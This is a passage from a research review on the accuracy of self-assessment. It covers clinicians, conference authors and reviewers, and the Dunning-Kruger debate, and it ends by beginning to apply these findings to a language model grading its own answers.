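The weakest residents' self-ratings on the nine competencies differed from the attending physicians' ratings by a total of 0.39 points, or about 0.04 points per competency. Compared with the nurses' ratings, these residents overrated themselves by 0.57 points per competency, mostly on interpersonal skills and professionalism. A researcher who had only the attending physicians' ratings would have concluded that weak residents judge their specific skills very well.

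The nurses used more of the scale than the other raters, and giving weak residents lower marks automatically widens the gap. But using more of the scale should also have widened the gap for the strongest residents, and it didn't. Nurses may see behaviour that attending physicians miss, such as how a resident treats patients and staff when no senior doctor is present. Unreliable ratings are a less likely explanation, because earlier studies at the same hospital found high reliability within and between rater groups.

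The strongest residents underrated themselves by about a quarter of a point per competency but overrated themselves overall. If they had simply averaged their competency ratings, their overall rating should have been too low as well. They must have based it partly on something else, such as a general belief about what kind of surgeon they were.

Asking clinicians to rate their performance on a specific task probably makes their self-assessments more accurate, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. Lipsett and colleagues describe a study in which trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology took a standardised test of technical skills and then rated their own performance. Their ratings correlated with those of the teaching staff at between .32 and .77. The trainees tended to rate themselves lower than the staff did, and even the weaker ones could identify what they had done badly. In another study,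 however, trainee surgeons overestimated their technical skills, and those with the lowest scores did so the most.

### Noticing uncertainty in the moment

Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr, two Canadian researchers in medical education, accept that doctors are bad at rating their general ability, but argue that patient safety depends mainly on a different skill.

Eva and Regehr (2011), in *Exploring the divergence between self-assessment and self-monitoring*, define self-assessment as a global judgment of one's ability in some area, and self-monitoring as a moment-by-moment awareness of whether one has the skill or knowledge to act in a particular situation. A surgeon assesses herself when she rates herself "above average at gallbladder operations", and monitors herself when she pauses during an operation and calls a colleague because the anatomy looks unfamiliar. She could be wrong about being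 above average and still call for help whenever she needs it.

Eva and Regehr (2008), in *"I'll Never Play Professional Football" and Other Fallacies of Self-Assessment*, argue that recognising when a case is beyond one's competence probably matters more for patients than knowing which courses to take. They also explain why a doctor could be good at monitoring her performance and still have an inflated opinion of herself. She may notice each time something goes badly but blame the circumstances, so that her failures never change her overall view of her ability.

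The title comes from a colleague who told Eva and Regehr that his self-assessment was fine, since he knew he would never play professional football. They reply that extreme cases prove very little, because almost anyone can name something they are obviously bad at. The dangerous weaknesses are the ones a person mistakes for strengths, and nobody can list those by introspection, because anyone who recognised such a weakness would no longer think it a strength.

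### The experiments

In *Knowing When to Look It Up*, Eva and Regehr (2007) tested whether people can monitor themselves by giving them a computer test with typed answers. The researchers recorded how long participants took, which questions they skipped and which subjects they chose to answer questions about. They also asked participants for the usual kind of self-assessment, such as how many questions they expected to get right.

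Participants took longer over questions they went on to answer incorrectly, and they tended to skip questions they were likely to get wrong. When they could choose between subjects, they chose them in an order that matched their accuracy. This last result is relevant to continuing education because it suggests that people can know which subjects they are better at. In the two studies in their 2011 paper, Eva and Regehr again found that performance was strongly related to skipping, response time and confidence in single answers, but only weakly to participants' overall self-assessments.

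In a similar experiment, Agrawal, Norman and Eva (2012, *Influences on medical students' self-regulated learning after test completion*) gave 67 medical students a multiple-choice test. The students first answered only the questions they felt confident about, then went back and gave their best answers to the rest.

They got 71% of the first group right and 40% of the second. Their confidence averaged 70 for correct answers and 46 for incorrect ones. When they could review the test with the correct answers marked, they spent 8.3 seconds on each question they had got wrong and 4.0 seconds on each they had got right. They paid particular attention to questions on which their confidence had misled them.

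The students clearly knew something about which answers to trust, but 29% of the answers they were confident enough to give straight away were wrong. Across all the students' pooled answers, the two success rates imply an AUROC of at most about 0.66 for the choice to answer or put off a question, whatever share of the questions they put off. Their confidence ratings may have separated right answers from wrong ones better, since a rating can express more than two levels of confidence.

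The same pattern appeared in the Canadian medical qualifying examination mentioned earlier, where more was at stake. The 3,597 candidates spent an average of 68.3 seconds on questions they first answered incorrectly and 56.5 seconds on those they first answered correctly. They changed about 8% of their right answers and 24% of their wrong ones, leaving roughly three in four wrong answers unchanged.

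### Does monitoring protect patients?

The experiments show that people can judge single answers much better than research on global ratings suggests, but not that doctors monitor themselves well enough to keep patients safe. A student who puts off a question already knows there is a question to answer and that one of the listed answers is correct. A doctor may have to notice that a case that seems routine isn't. If nothing about the case makes her uneasy, she has no reason to slow down, just as the students had no reason to put off the questions they felt sure about.

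A doctor also has to act on her doubts. Fraundorf and colleagues report that people are generally more likely to look something up or ask for help when they are less confident, but sometimes do neither even when their confidence is low. Asking takes time, and it can make a doctor look incompetent to colleagues or supervisors. In the experiments, putting off a question had neither drawback.

Fraundorf and colleagues also disagree with Eva and Regehr about how much global judgments matter. A doctor can use monitoring to identify the patients she is least sure about, but not to judge whether she knows enough about high blood pressure to treat them at all. If she has good discrimination but poor calibration, she could know which cases to worry about most and still ask for help too rarely.

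Eva and Regehr's own work gives little support to global self-ratings. In a later talk, *The real problem of self-assessment*, Regehr (2021) still concludes that people are generally poor at assessing themselves and are least likely to see their weaknesses where they most need to. In their 2008 paper, Eva and Regehr propose that researchers stop asking how well doctors rate themselves, or how to improve those ratings, and instead study how to get doctors to seek outside information about their performance, believe it and act on it.

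They support this advice with a finding from an Ontario programme that assesses family doctors' competence. Working in isolation was the second-best predictor of incompetence there. Doctors who work alone have fewer colleagues to correct them, but weaker doctors may also be more likely to end up working alone.

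## How well do researchers judge their own papers and reviews?

When researchers submit a paper to a journal or conference, other researchers in the field review it, and an editor or committee uses the reviews to decide whether to publish it. The reviews and the decision provide a rough check on authors' opinions of their own papers, but hardly anyone checks reviewers' opinions of their own reviews. Most of the recent evidence comes from large machine learning conferences, which review full papers and can survey thousands of authors at once.

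### Predicting acceptance

For *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022), Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues surveyed authors at NeurIPS 2021, one of the largest of these conferences, shortly after the submission deadline. They asked authors for the probability that the conference would accept each of their papers, and told them it had accepted about 21% of papers over the previous four years.

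Authors' median estimate of their paper's chance of acceptance was 70%, and the mean was 67.7%. Only 27% of the estimates were for papers the conference accepted, so authors overestimated their chances by about 41 percentage points on average. Estimates of up to 35% were well calibrated. Above that, they had no correlation with the outcome, so papers given a 90% chance were accepted no more often on average than papers given 50%.

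Experience helped only a little, if at all. Authors invited to review for the conference had a mean Brier score of 0.36, and those invited to oversee other reviewers had 0.33, a difference that could be due to chance. Answering 50% for every paper would have scored 0.25, and repeating the 21% given in the question would have scored about 0.20.

Some authors may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked, although the researchers promised confidentiality. The researchers also received only about a quarter of the possible answers. And authors were predicting what the committee would do, which is different from judging how good the paper is. But authors seem to overrate quality too. Rastogi and colleagues describe a small survey by Gardner and others at an Australasian engineering education conference, in which 75% of authors rated their own paper above the average of its reviewers' ratings.

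### Choosing between two of their own papers

Authors did better at ranking their papers. Rastogi and colleagues asked authors with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random rankings.

The decisions themselves are unreliable. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at the same conference in which two independent committees reviewed a random 10% of submissions. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of these papers. At an acceptance rate of about 26%, that means each committee rejected nearly half of the papers the other accepted.

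Suppose we used the second committee's decisions to guess which of two papers the first committee had accepted, tossing a coin whenever the second committee accepted both or rejected both. With these figures, we would be wrong about 30% of the time. The authors' 34% is not much worse, even though two papers by the same author are probably closer in quality than two random ones.

When two co-authors ranked the same pair of papers they had written together, they disagreed about which was better 32% of the time. If there is a true order, and co-authors make mistakes equally often and independently, each must be wrong about 20% of the time (because 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that there may be no objective order.

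### How a ranking can correct review scores

The statistician Weijie Su proposed the isotonic mechanism, which uses authors' rankings of their own papers but not how highly they rate them. Suppose an author submits three papers. In the table, "quality" is the average score a very large number of reviewers would give a paper, which nobody knows in practice.

| Paper | Quality | Author's self-score | Reviewers' score | Adjusted score |
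|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 9 | 5 | 5.5 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Total squared error | | 22 | 5 | 2.5 |

The author's self-scores are 2 or 3 points too high. Averaging them with the reviewers' scores would give 7, 7 and 5.5, with a total squared error of 6.25, which is higher than the error from using the reviewers' scores alone. But her ranking is correct, and it would stay the same if she added another 3 points to every score.

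The mechanism works as follows:

1. Before seeing any reviews, the author ranks her papers: A, B, C.
2. The reviewers score the papers, giving 5, 6 and 4.
3. A program looks for papers that outscore one the author ranked above them. B has a 6 and A has a 5, so the program replaces both scores with their average, 5.5.
4. If the new average conflicts with a neighbouring paper, the program averages that paper in as well, and continues until the scores follow the ranking.

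The result is the set of scores closest to the reviewers' scores that agrees with the author's order. If $y_i$ is the reviewers' score for paper $i$, $r_i$ the adjusted score, and $\pi(1)$ the paper the author ranks first, the program solves

$$\min_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - r_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_{\pi(1)} \ge r_{\pi(2)} \ge \dots \ge r_{\pi(n)}$$

The adjusted scores always add up to the same total as the reviewers' scores, here 15, so an author can shift points between her papers but can't raise all their scores. If she had ranked C first, all three papers would have received a 5, and the total squared error would have been 5 again.

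### When honesty is the author's best choice

Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, proves that an author maximises her expected payoff by ranking her papers truthfully if three assumptions hold:

- She knows the true order of her papers.
- The random errors in the reviewers' scores follow the same distribution for every paper.
- Her payoff is the sum of a payoff from each paper, which depends on the adjusted score in the same way for all of them, never falls as the score rises, and is convex. Convex means that each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before.

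Convexity matters because a false ranking tends to make the program average scores that it would otherwise have kept separate. Suppose the reviewers make no errors and give the three papers 7, 5 and 4, and the author's payoff is the sum of the squared scores. She gets 49 + 25 + 16 = 90 if she ranks honestly, but if she swaps A and B, the scores become 6, 6 and 4, and she gets 88.

The assumption is plausible for an author who hopes for a best paper award, since prestige rises steeply at the top of the scale, but it fails for one who only wants as many acceptances as possible. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023) gives the example of an author with three papers, where the quality of one is 2 points above the acceptance threshold and the other two are each 1 point below it. If she ranks them honestly, the conference accepts one. If she ranks the best paper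 last, the program averages all three to exactly the threshold, and the conference accepts them all.

The first assumption doesn't have to hold exactly. A 2025 revision of the same work, Su's *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, extends the proof to authors who know only part of the truth about their papers. Disagreement between co-authors is therefore less of a problem for the theory, although a wrong ranking still makes the adjusted scores less accurate.

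### The ICML 2023 experiment

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, tried the method on real papers. They asked authors at ICML, another large machine learning conference, to rank their own submissions, and told them that the rankings would not affect any decisions. They received 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 papers.

To test the mechanism, they picked one review score for each paper at random, adjusted it using authors' rankings of their own papers, and compared it with the average of the paper's other scores. The adjustment reduced the mean squared error by 19% to 23%, depending on how they combined the rankings of co-authors. A real conference averages three or four scores per paper, so a ranking has less noise to remove.

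Part of this improvement doesn't depend on authors ranking their papers correctly. Suppose two papers both deserve a 5, but the reviewers give them 4 and 6. If the author ranks them by coin toss, there is a 50% chance that the program will average the scores, giving both papers the correct 5. When scores are this noisy and an author's papers are similar in quality, averaging helps even if the ranking contains no information.

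Comparing the review scores of the papers that authors ranked highest and lowest among their own is a more direct test of their insight. On ICML's 10-point scale, the highest-ranked papers averaged 4.80 before authors replied to the reviews, and the lowest-ranked averaged 4.50. The conference accepted 38% of the highest-ranked papers and 26% of the lowest-ranked. For 42.2% of authors, the lowest-ranked paper scored at least as well as the highest-ranked one. Authors had estimated the chance of this at 36.6% on average, so they were much better calibrated about this comparison than the NeurIPS authors were about acceptance.

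Citations are a standard that doesn't depend on the same reviewers. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) counted citations to 1,527 of the ranked papers over 16 months. The table compares citations to each author's top and bottom papers, ranked first by the author and then by final review score.

| Papers sorted by | Accepted, top | Accepted, bottom | Rejected, top | Rejected, bottom |
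|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Review scores | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

The papers that authors ranked first received about twice as many citations, and review scores were worse at separating more-cited papers from less-cited ones. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were ranked first by at least one author, though five were ranked last by at least one.

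For accepted papers, the advantage of authors' rankings over review scores comes mostly from a few very successful papers. One received 979 citations. Its authors had ranked it first among their submissions, but the reviewers preferred the others. At the 75th percentile, the two methods did equally well, with 21 citations for the top-ranked papers and 15 for the bottom-ranked ones. Authors may also promote their favourites more, which would raise citations even if the favourites were no better. The researchers found that self-citations and early online posting did not explain the result, but talks and word of mouth are harder to rule out.

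All these rankings came from authors with nothing to gain by lying. Only 59.4% said they would probably submit the same ranking if it counted. For example, Su, Zhang and colleagues expect that some professors would favour a student who is looking for a job. *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025) adds that authors could try different strategies from year to year, and that the mechanism can't help authors who submit only one paper.

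ICML has since started to use the rankings, but cautiously. It flags papers whose adjusted scores differ greatly from their original ones, according to Su and Su in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*. The area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, can then recheck the reviews or recruit another reviewer, but they aren't told whether the authors thought the scores too high or too low. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rejoinder* that a randomised experiment on the effect of ranking length is under way at ICML.

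### Do confident reviewers write better reviews?

Many conferences ask reviewers how confident they are, which is the closest most reviewers come to grading themselves. On the NeurIPS scale, reproduced in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), a 1 means "an educated guess" and a 4 means the reviewer is confident but not absolutely certain that the evaluation is correct.

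These confidence ratings are almost unrelated to how often reviews mention various aspects of the paper, such as its clarity. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) found correlations that were all between −.02 and .04 at NeurIPS and ICLR, another large machine learning conference. This is only indirect evidence about quality, because a review can mention every aspect of a paper and still be wrong about them.

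Part of the problem may be that reviewers use little of the scale. Across the 34,402 reviews in *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (2025), average confidence was about 3.6 to 3.8 at each conference. If nearly everyone chooses a 3 or a 4, the ratings can't separate good reviews from bad ones very well.

At ICML 2023, more confident reviewers didn't agree with each other more, although we would expect them to if they were more accurate. The correlation between reviewers' confidence and the spread of a paper's scores was only .02. However, Su, Zhang and colleagues found that more confident reviewers' scores conflicted less with the authors' own rankings. This mixed evidence makes it risky to treat confident reviewers as the outside standard, as Yan, Su and Fan (2023) did in an earlier test of the mechanism, *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family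 Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review*.

Experience isn't a reliable guide to review quality either. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey at NeurIPS 2020 in which the researchers overseeing the reviews rated less experienced reviewers slightly higher than experienced ones. Specific knowledge may matter more. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites evidence that editors give higher ratings to reviews by people with a background in statistics or epidemiology.

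### Planted errors

Some researchers have inserted errors into papers and counted how many the reviewers find, which avoids relying on anyone's opinion. In the best-known experiment, the *British Medical Journal* sent its reviewers three reports of medical trials, each with nine major errors. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, 607 reviewers were invited and found an average of 2.6 errors. *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages from 2.58 to about 3 for the three papers. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that in studies of this kind, no reviewer found every error and some found none.

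The average reviewer therefore missed about two-thirds of the major errors, but we can't tell from these counts whether reviewers knew their reviews were incomplete. A reviewer who finds three errors and suspects there are more judges her own review more accurately than one who finds three and declares the paper otherwise sound. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask reviewers how many errors they think they missed.

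### Reviewing the reviews

Goldberg and colleagues collected 24,638 evaluations of reviews at NeurIPS 2022, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The evaluators were the papers' authors, other reviewers of the same papers, the researchers overseeing them, and outsiders. Nobody graded their own review, so the study can't show how accurate reviewers' self-grades are, but it does show that other people's opinions would be a weak standard for checking them.

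In a randomised trial, 458 evaluators each read one of ten reviews, either the original or a version that the researchers had padded with repetition and filler. The padding nearly tripled the average length. The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. A padded review had a 64% chance of outscoring its original, with ties counting as half.

Authors also favored reviews that recommended accepting their papers. The researchers compared pairs of reviews of the same paper that were similar in length and that other evaluators had rated about equally. Authors rated the reviews recommending acceptance 1.4 points higher than those recommending rejection, though they had nothing to gain by it. When two people evaluated the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better 28% to 32% of the time.

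There seems to be no meta-analysis of how accurately reviewers grade their own reviews, and few studies have tested it directly. The meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools trials that compared reviews with and without measures such as training, but it does not include reviewers' ratings of their own reviews.

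## Why do people misjudge their own work?

In several of these studies, including those of the students in Jaén and the surgical residents, the weakest performers overrated themselves the most. The best-known explanation is that people who lack a skill can't see their own mistakes. But pure guesswork can produce much the same pattern. People also miss mistakes in their own work they might catch in someone else's.

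### Missing knowledge

Kruger and Dunning (1999) argue in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* that doing a task well and checking it often take the same knowledge. A student who doesn't know a grammar rule will break it and find nothing wrong when she rereads her sentence.

The researchers gave undergraduates at Cornell University four tests. In the first, students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and their score was how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The other three tests had 20 logic questions from a guide for law school applicants, 20 grammar questions, and ten logic puzzles about cards. Students then estimated their percentile rank among their peers, where 50 is average. For the jokes, they ranked their general ability to recognise what's funny. For the other tests, the table gives their estimated rank on the test itself.

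| Test | Students | Bottom quarter: actual rank | Bottom quarter: estimated rank | Top quarter: actual rank | Top quarter: estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 65 | 12 | 58 | Not given | Not given |
| Logic | 45 | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

The bottom quarter also overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly. They thought they had 14.2 of the 20 logic questions right when they had 9.6, and 5.5 of the 10 card puzzles when they had 0.3.

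On Kruger and Dunning's grammar test, the top quarter of students underrated their rank, apparently because they overrated everyone else. They estimated 16.9 correct answers and had 16.4, yet placed themselves 19 percentile points too low. A few weeks later, Kruger and Dunning invited the top and bottom quarters back to grade five classmates' tests. The grades the top students gave correlated with the actual scores at .66 on average, compared with .37 for the bottom students. After grading, the top students raised their estimates of their own rank, but the bottom students did not lower theirs. A lack of knowledge explains the bottom students' less accurate grading more easily than vanity does.

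Kruger and Dunning then tried to teach the missing knowledge. A typical card puzzle shows four cards, A, 7, B and 4, with the rule that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. To test the rule, you need to turn over only A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number can break it. A common wrong answer is A and 7. A student who believes that the 7 tests the rule will make the same mistake when she checks her answer.

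After the 140 students had finished the puzzles and estimated their scores, a random half spent about ten minutes on a training packet on how to solve such problems. The other half did an unrelated task. All of them then marked each of their own answers right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, the 19 trained students judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, and the 18 untrained students judged 3.5 correctly. The trained students cut their estimated score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained ones raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

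The training came after the test, so it can't have changed anyone's score, only their ability to judge their answers. This is good evidence that people miss errors because they lack knowledge, but weaker evidence that low scorers have poor self-insight in general, because the trained students were marking their tests with something close to an answer key. Counting correct verdicts also favours high scorers. A student who marks all ten of her answers as right without checking them will have as many correct verdicts as correct answers.

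Ignorance is probably most misleading when people have a wrong rule rather than no rule. Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, gives the example of £100 invested at 5% interest, compounded annually for 20 years. The investment grows to £265, but people who think it grows by the same amount each year answer £200 and feel quite sure of it. People with no theory about interest are more aware that they don't know.

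Kruger and Dunning don't expect the effect everywhere. A basketball coach can recognise a good dunk without being able to do one, and most people know that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs.

### How much of the pattern is statistical?

Suppose students have no idea how well they did on a test, and most of them think they are a little above average. Their guesses would average the 65th percentile, whatever their score.

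| Quarter, by test score | Average actual rank | Average self-estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 65 | +52.5 |
| Second | 37.5 | 65 | +27.5 |
| Third | 62.5 | 65 | +2.5 |
| Top | 87.5 | 65 | −22.5 |

On Kruger and Dunning's logic test, the bottom quarter of scorers placed themselves 50 percentile points too high, and the top quarter placed themselves 18 points too low. The bottom quarter's error was more than twice as large, even though all four quarters knew equally little about how they ranked.

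Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this objection, arguing that regression to the mean would make the errors of the lowest and highest scorers about equal in size. That is true only if the average guess is the 50th percentile. When people are optimistic on average, their optimism increases the overestimates at the bottom and reduces the underestimates at the top.

The same thing happens if everyone has a little insight. Let $p$ be a student's actual rank and $b$ the number of ranks by which her estimate rises for each rank she gains. If estimates average 65, then

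$$\text{error} = 15 - (1 - b)(p - 50)$$

With $b = 0.3$ for everyone, people in the bottom quarter place themselves 41 ranks too high, and people in the top quarter 11 ranks too low. In 2002, Joachim Krueger (a different person from Justin Kruger) and Ross Mueller argued that this pattern comes from regression to the mean combined with a general tendency to feel better than average. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues call a version of this explanation the "noise-plus-bias" account in *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022).

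Luck adds to the problem. A student who usually gets 12 questions right might get 9 on a bad day and still estimate 12. Her low score puts her in the bottom group and also makes her look overconfident by 3. *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence* (Feld, Sauermann and de Grip, 2017) shows that such measurement errors can create the pattern even if skill and overconfidence are unrelated. According to Dunning, the researchers measured skill separately by sorting economics students by their grades in earlier courses, then compared their expected and actual scores on a new exam. The effect was smaller but still there. Luck on the exam therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the guesswork in the table still could be, because it would produce the same errors however well the researchers measured skill.

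The ends of the scale also matter, because a student with no right answers can't underestimate her score and one with a perfect score can't overestimate it. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) builds these limits into a model with no psychological explanation, and the model fits the paper's data almost perfectly.

### Do low performers have less insight?

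A graph that groups people into quarters by score therefore can't show whether weak performers know less about their own work than strong ones. Later researchers have looked for other evidence.

If less able people know themselves less well, their self-estimates should scatter more widely around the general trend. Gignac and Zajenkowski tested this in 2020 by comparing people's scores on an intelligence test with their own estimates of their intelligence. The errors were about equally large across the range of scores. Hiller's *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) attributes this result to how they recoded people's answers, but *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect*, a reply to Hiller, reports that the effect did not appear even with the recoding he recommended. However, intelligence is a general ability, and people may judge their performance on a finished test differently.

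Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, repeated the grammar and logic tests with about 3,500 people each. Their model contains an error rate, $\varepsilon$, which is the probability that someone misjudges whether an answer was right. If $P$ is the probability of a right answer, then the probability that the person believes it was right is

$$(1 - \varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1 - P)$$

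With an error rate of 0.4 in judging single answers, someone who gets 5 of 20 questions right will believe she got 9 right, and someone who gets 15 right will believe she got 11. The weaker performer overrates herself and the stronger one underrates herself, even though they judge single answers equally well. In the full model, people also combine this evidence with their earlier beliefs about their ability, which can push all the estimates up or down.

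Jansen and colleagues compared two versions of a model, one in which everyone is equally likely to misjudge an answer and one in which this error rate falls as the test score rises. The second version fitted better on both the grammar and logic tests, and the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. But high scorers were only slightly better at judging their answers. On the grammar test, the best-fitting error rate is 0.425 for someone with 5 right answers and 0.375 for someone with 15. On the logic test, the two rates are about 0.46 and 0.39. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5, so by this estimate nobody judged their answers well. Letting the rate vary reduced the model's squared error by only 1% to 2%.

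McIntosh and colleagues asked why weak performers might judge their answers less accurately. They gave 151 students and graduates 48 visual puzzles to measure their skill, then gave them 90 more and asked them to rate their confidence after each answer. Each puzzle had two possible solutions.

The researchers distinguish two kinds of insight, metacognitive sensitivity and metacognitive efficiency. Sensitivity is how well a person's confidence ratings separate her right answers from her wrong ones. Efficiency is her sensitivity divided by the information she had for solving the puzzles. Suppose a strong solver scores 2.0 for solving and 1.6 for sensitivity, and a weak one scores 1.0 and 0.8. The strong solver's confidence is more informative, but both have an efficiency of 0.8.

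Weak solvers had lower sensitivity and were less confident than strong solvers, but efficiency was unrelated to performance. Whether people overestimated themselves depended overwhelmingly on how badly they had scored, and differences in insight did not explain it. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that their results refute Kruger and Dunning's account.

The two large experiments are compatible because someone who guesses more often will misjudge more of her answers, as Jansen and colleagues found, even if she uses what she knows equally well. The refutation is probably too strong for tasks like the card puzzles, where a wrong rule can make someone confidently wrong ten times in a row. The visual puzzles mostly left weak solvers unsure.

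In a newer study, *Talking the talk, not walking the walk* (2026), Dawson and de Meza argue that the effect is reversed and more able people are more overconfident. As they explain in *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* (2026), they started from the idea of grouping people by expected rather than actual score. Grouping by expectation has the opposite flaw, because people whose guesses happen to be unusually high land in the top group. They therefore used a method that allows for randomness in both scores and guesses, and found that people with high expectations did better and overrated themselves more. The direction of the effect depends so heavily on how researchers treat noise that neither result is secure.

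Dunning replies to the critics that weak performers misjudge themselves whatever the cause. He cites a study of more than 1,100 medical students, where those who got a D+ or lower on their final exam had expected a B− on average. Their teachers have to deal with that error even if it comes from noisy guesses and general optimism. The cause still matters for choosing a remedy, since teaching a student to recognise her mistakes won't help much if she never looked for them.

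### Flattering motives and poor feedback

People may also overrate their work because they want it to be good. Kim, Chiu and Bregant (2015), in *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It*, tested this with 143 students and ten visual puns (for example, "history history history" stands for history repeating itself). The researchers waited until after the test to tell students what it measured. They told some that it measured visual aptitude and others that it measured language ability, which they linked to stereotypically female activities so that it would seem less important to men.

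The description of the test changed how men rated themselves. According to the lines Kim and colleagues fitted to the results, a man who ranked at 12.5 would put himself at about 51 if he thought the test measured visual aptitude, but at 31 if he thought it measured language ability. The correlation between men's estimated and actual ranks was .37 for visual aptitude and .88 for language ability. Women's estimates did not become more accurate. Their correlation was .43 for visual aptitude and .16 for language ability.

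Men's accurate ranking of themselves once they stopped caring suggests that they had known roughly how they did all along. But the .88 figure comes from only about 19 men, and it seems too high for people who hadn't seen anyone else's answers. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that women may have inferred that they had done well because the test suits women. Jansen and colleagues cite earlier work in which incentives for accurate self-assessment did not reduce the errors, which suggests that most people aren't deliberately exaggerating. Wishful thinking could still explain the errors, because people who sincerely believe an inflated view of their work can't correct it even when they are paid to be accurate.

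Dawson and de Meza propose that sincere overconfidence could have evolved because it signals ability. High self-belief leads to bad decisions, but it harms able people less because they fail less often. It can therefore be a credible signal, much as a peacock's heavy tail signals health. The theory explains why people in general might overrate themselves, but it does little to explain why they misjudge a particular essay.

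Motives can bias self-grading more when feedback is poor. Kruger and Dunning suggest that Cornell students still misjudged their grammar after years of schooling because people seldom hear criticism in everyday life, and because failure is easier to explain away than success. A student needs skill, effort and perhaps some luck to succeed. If she fails, any one of these could be missing, so she can blame her luck rather than her skill.

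Even clear feedback may not be enough for people to recognise their mistakes. Dunning describes a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, of whom 36 failed a test. Only three of the 36 realised that they had failed. After watching a video of their own performance, 17 did. The video seems to have helped, but the other 19 still didn't realise that they had failed, perhaps because they didn't know what good resuscitation looks like.

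### Commitment to one's own answer

If missing knowledge were the only problem, people would judge an argument equally well no matter who they thought wrote it. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this by presenting people's own arguments to them as someone else's.

In the first experiment, 237 Americans solved five short logic problems online. For each problem, they chose one of five answers and wrote an argument for it. They then saw all five problems again, each with their earlier answer, plus an answer and argument supposedly from another participant. They could change their answer if the argument convinced them.

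On the fourth problem, the researchers swapped the answers. They told participants who had chosen a wrong answer that they had chosen the right one, and presented their actual answer and argument as another participant's. They told participants who had been right that they had chosen a common wrong answer. At the end, the researchers described the trick, asked whether people had noticed it, and analysed the results of those who had not.

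The second experiment, with 174 people, added a step at the beginning. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their minds. The rest was the same.

| Participants who did not report noticing the swap | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all participants | 47% | 54% |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been wrong | 66% | 69% |
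| Rejected it when their answer had been right | 41% | 43% |
| Had the right answer before the swap | 41% | 43% |
| Had the right answer after it | 62% | 64% |

When participants judged an argument they had written a few minutes earlier as someone else's, more than half rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong. Writing the argument had not made them more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one. In the second experiment, 20% of those whose intuitive answer was wrong changed it while writing, as did 24% of those whose answer was right. If we treat keeping an answer as a verdict that it is correct, this gives an AUROC of about 0.48, no better than chance. When they judged the same arguments as someone else's, the AUROC was 0.63.

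Simply seeing the problem again can't explain the improvement, because participants in the second experiment had already seen it twice when they wrote their arguments. But the swap also narrowed their choice to two prominent answers, one of which was always right, and it is easier to compare two answers than to find the flaw in one.

Another weakness is the exclusion of participants who reported noticing the swap. In the first experiment, 64% of people who had solved the problem correctly reported noticing it, compared with 41% of those who hadn't. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that some of the remaining participants may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. But Trouche and colleagues found that only about a third of those who said they had noticed the swap could identify the altered problem, so some of them probably hadn't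 noticed it.

The swap changed both who had supposedly written the argument and which answer the participants believed was theirs. In the first experiment, 41% of the people who had been right gave up their correct answer for a wrong one after reading that the wrong one was theirs. Many were defending whichever answer they thought they had given, so being better at judging other people's arguments doesn't fully explain the results.

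Trouche and colleagues think disagreement matters more than authorship, because people examine an argument more carefully when they disagree with its conclusion. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report a related experiment in which people read equally strong arguments from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources. The source did not seem to affect how they evaluated the arguments. A person might therefore be less critical of a stranger's argument when it supports the answer she has already chosen.

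### What the explanations predict for a grader without vanity

A language model could misjudge its own answers for several of the same reasons people misjudge theirs, even though it may have no self-esteem to protect. The explanations differ on when errors should occur and what should reduce them.

| Explanation | Prediction for such a grader |
|---|---|
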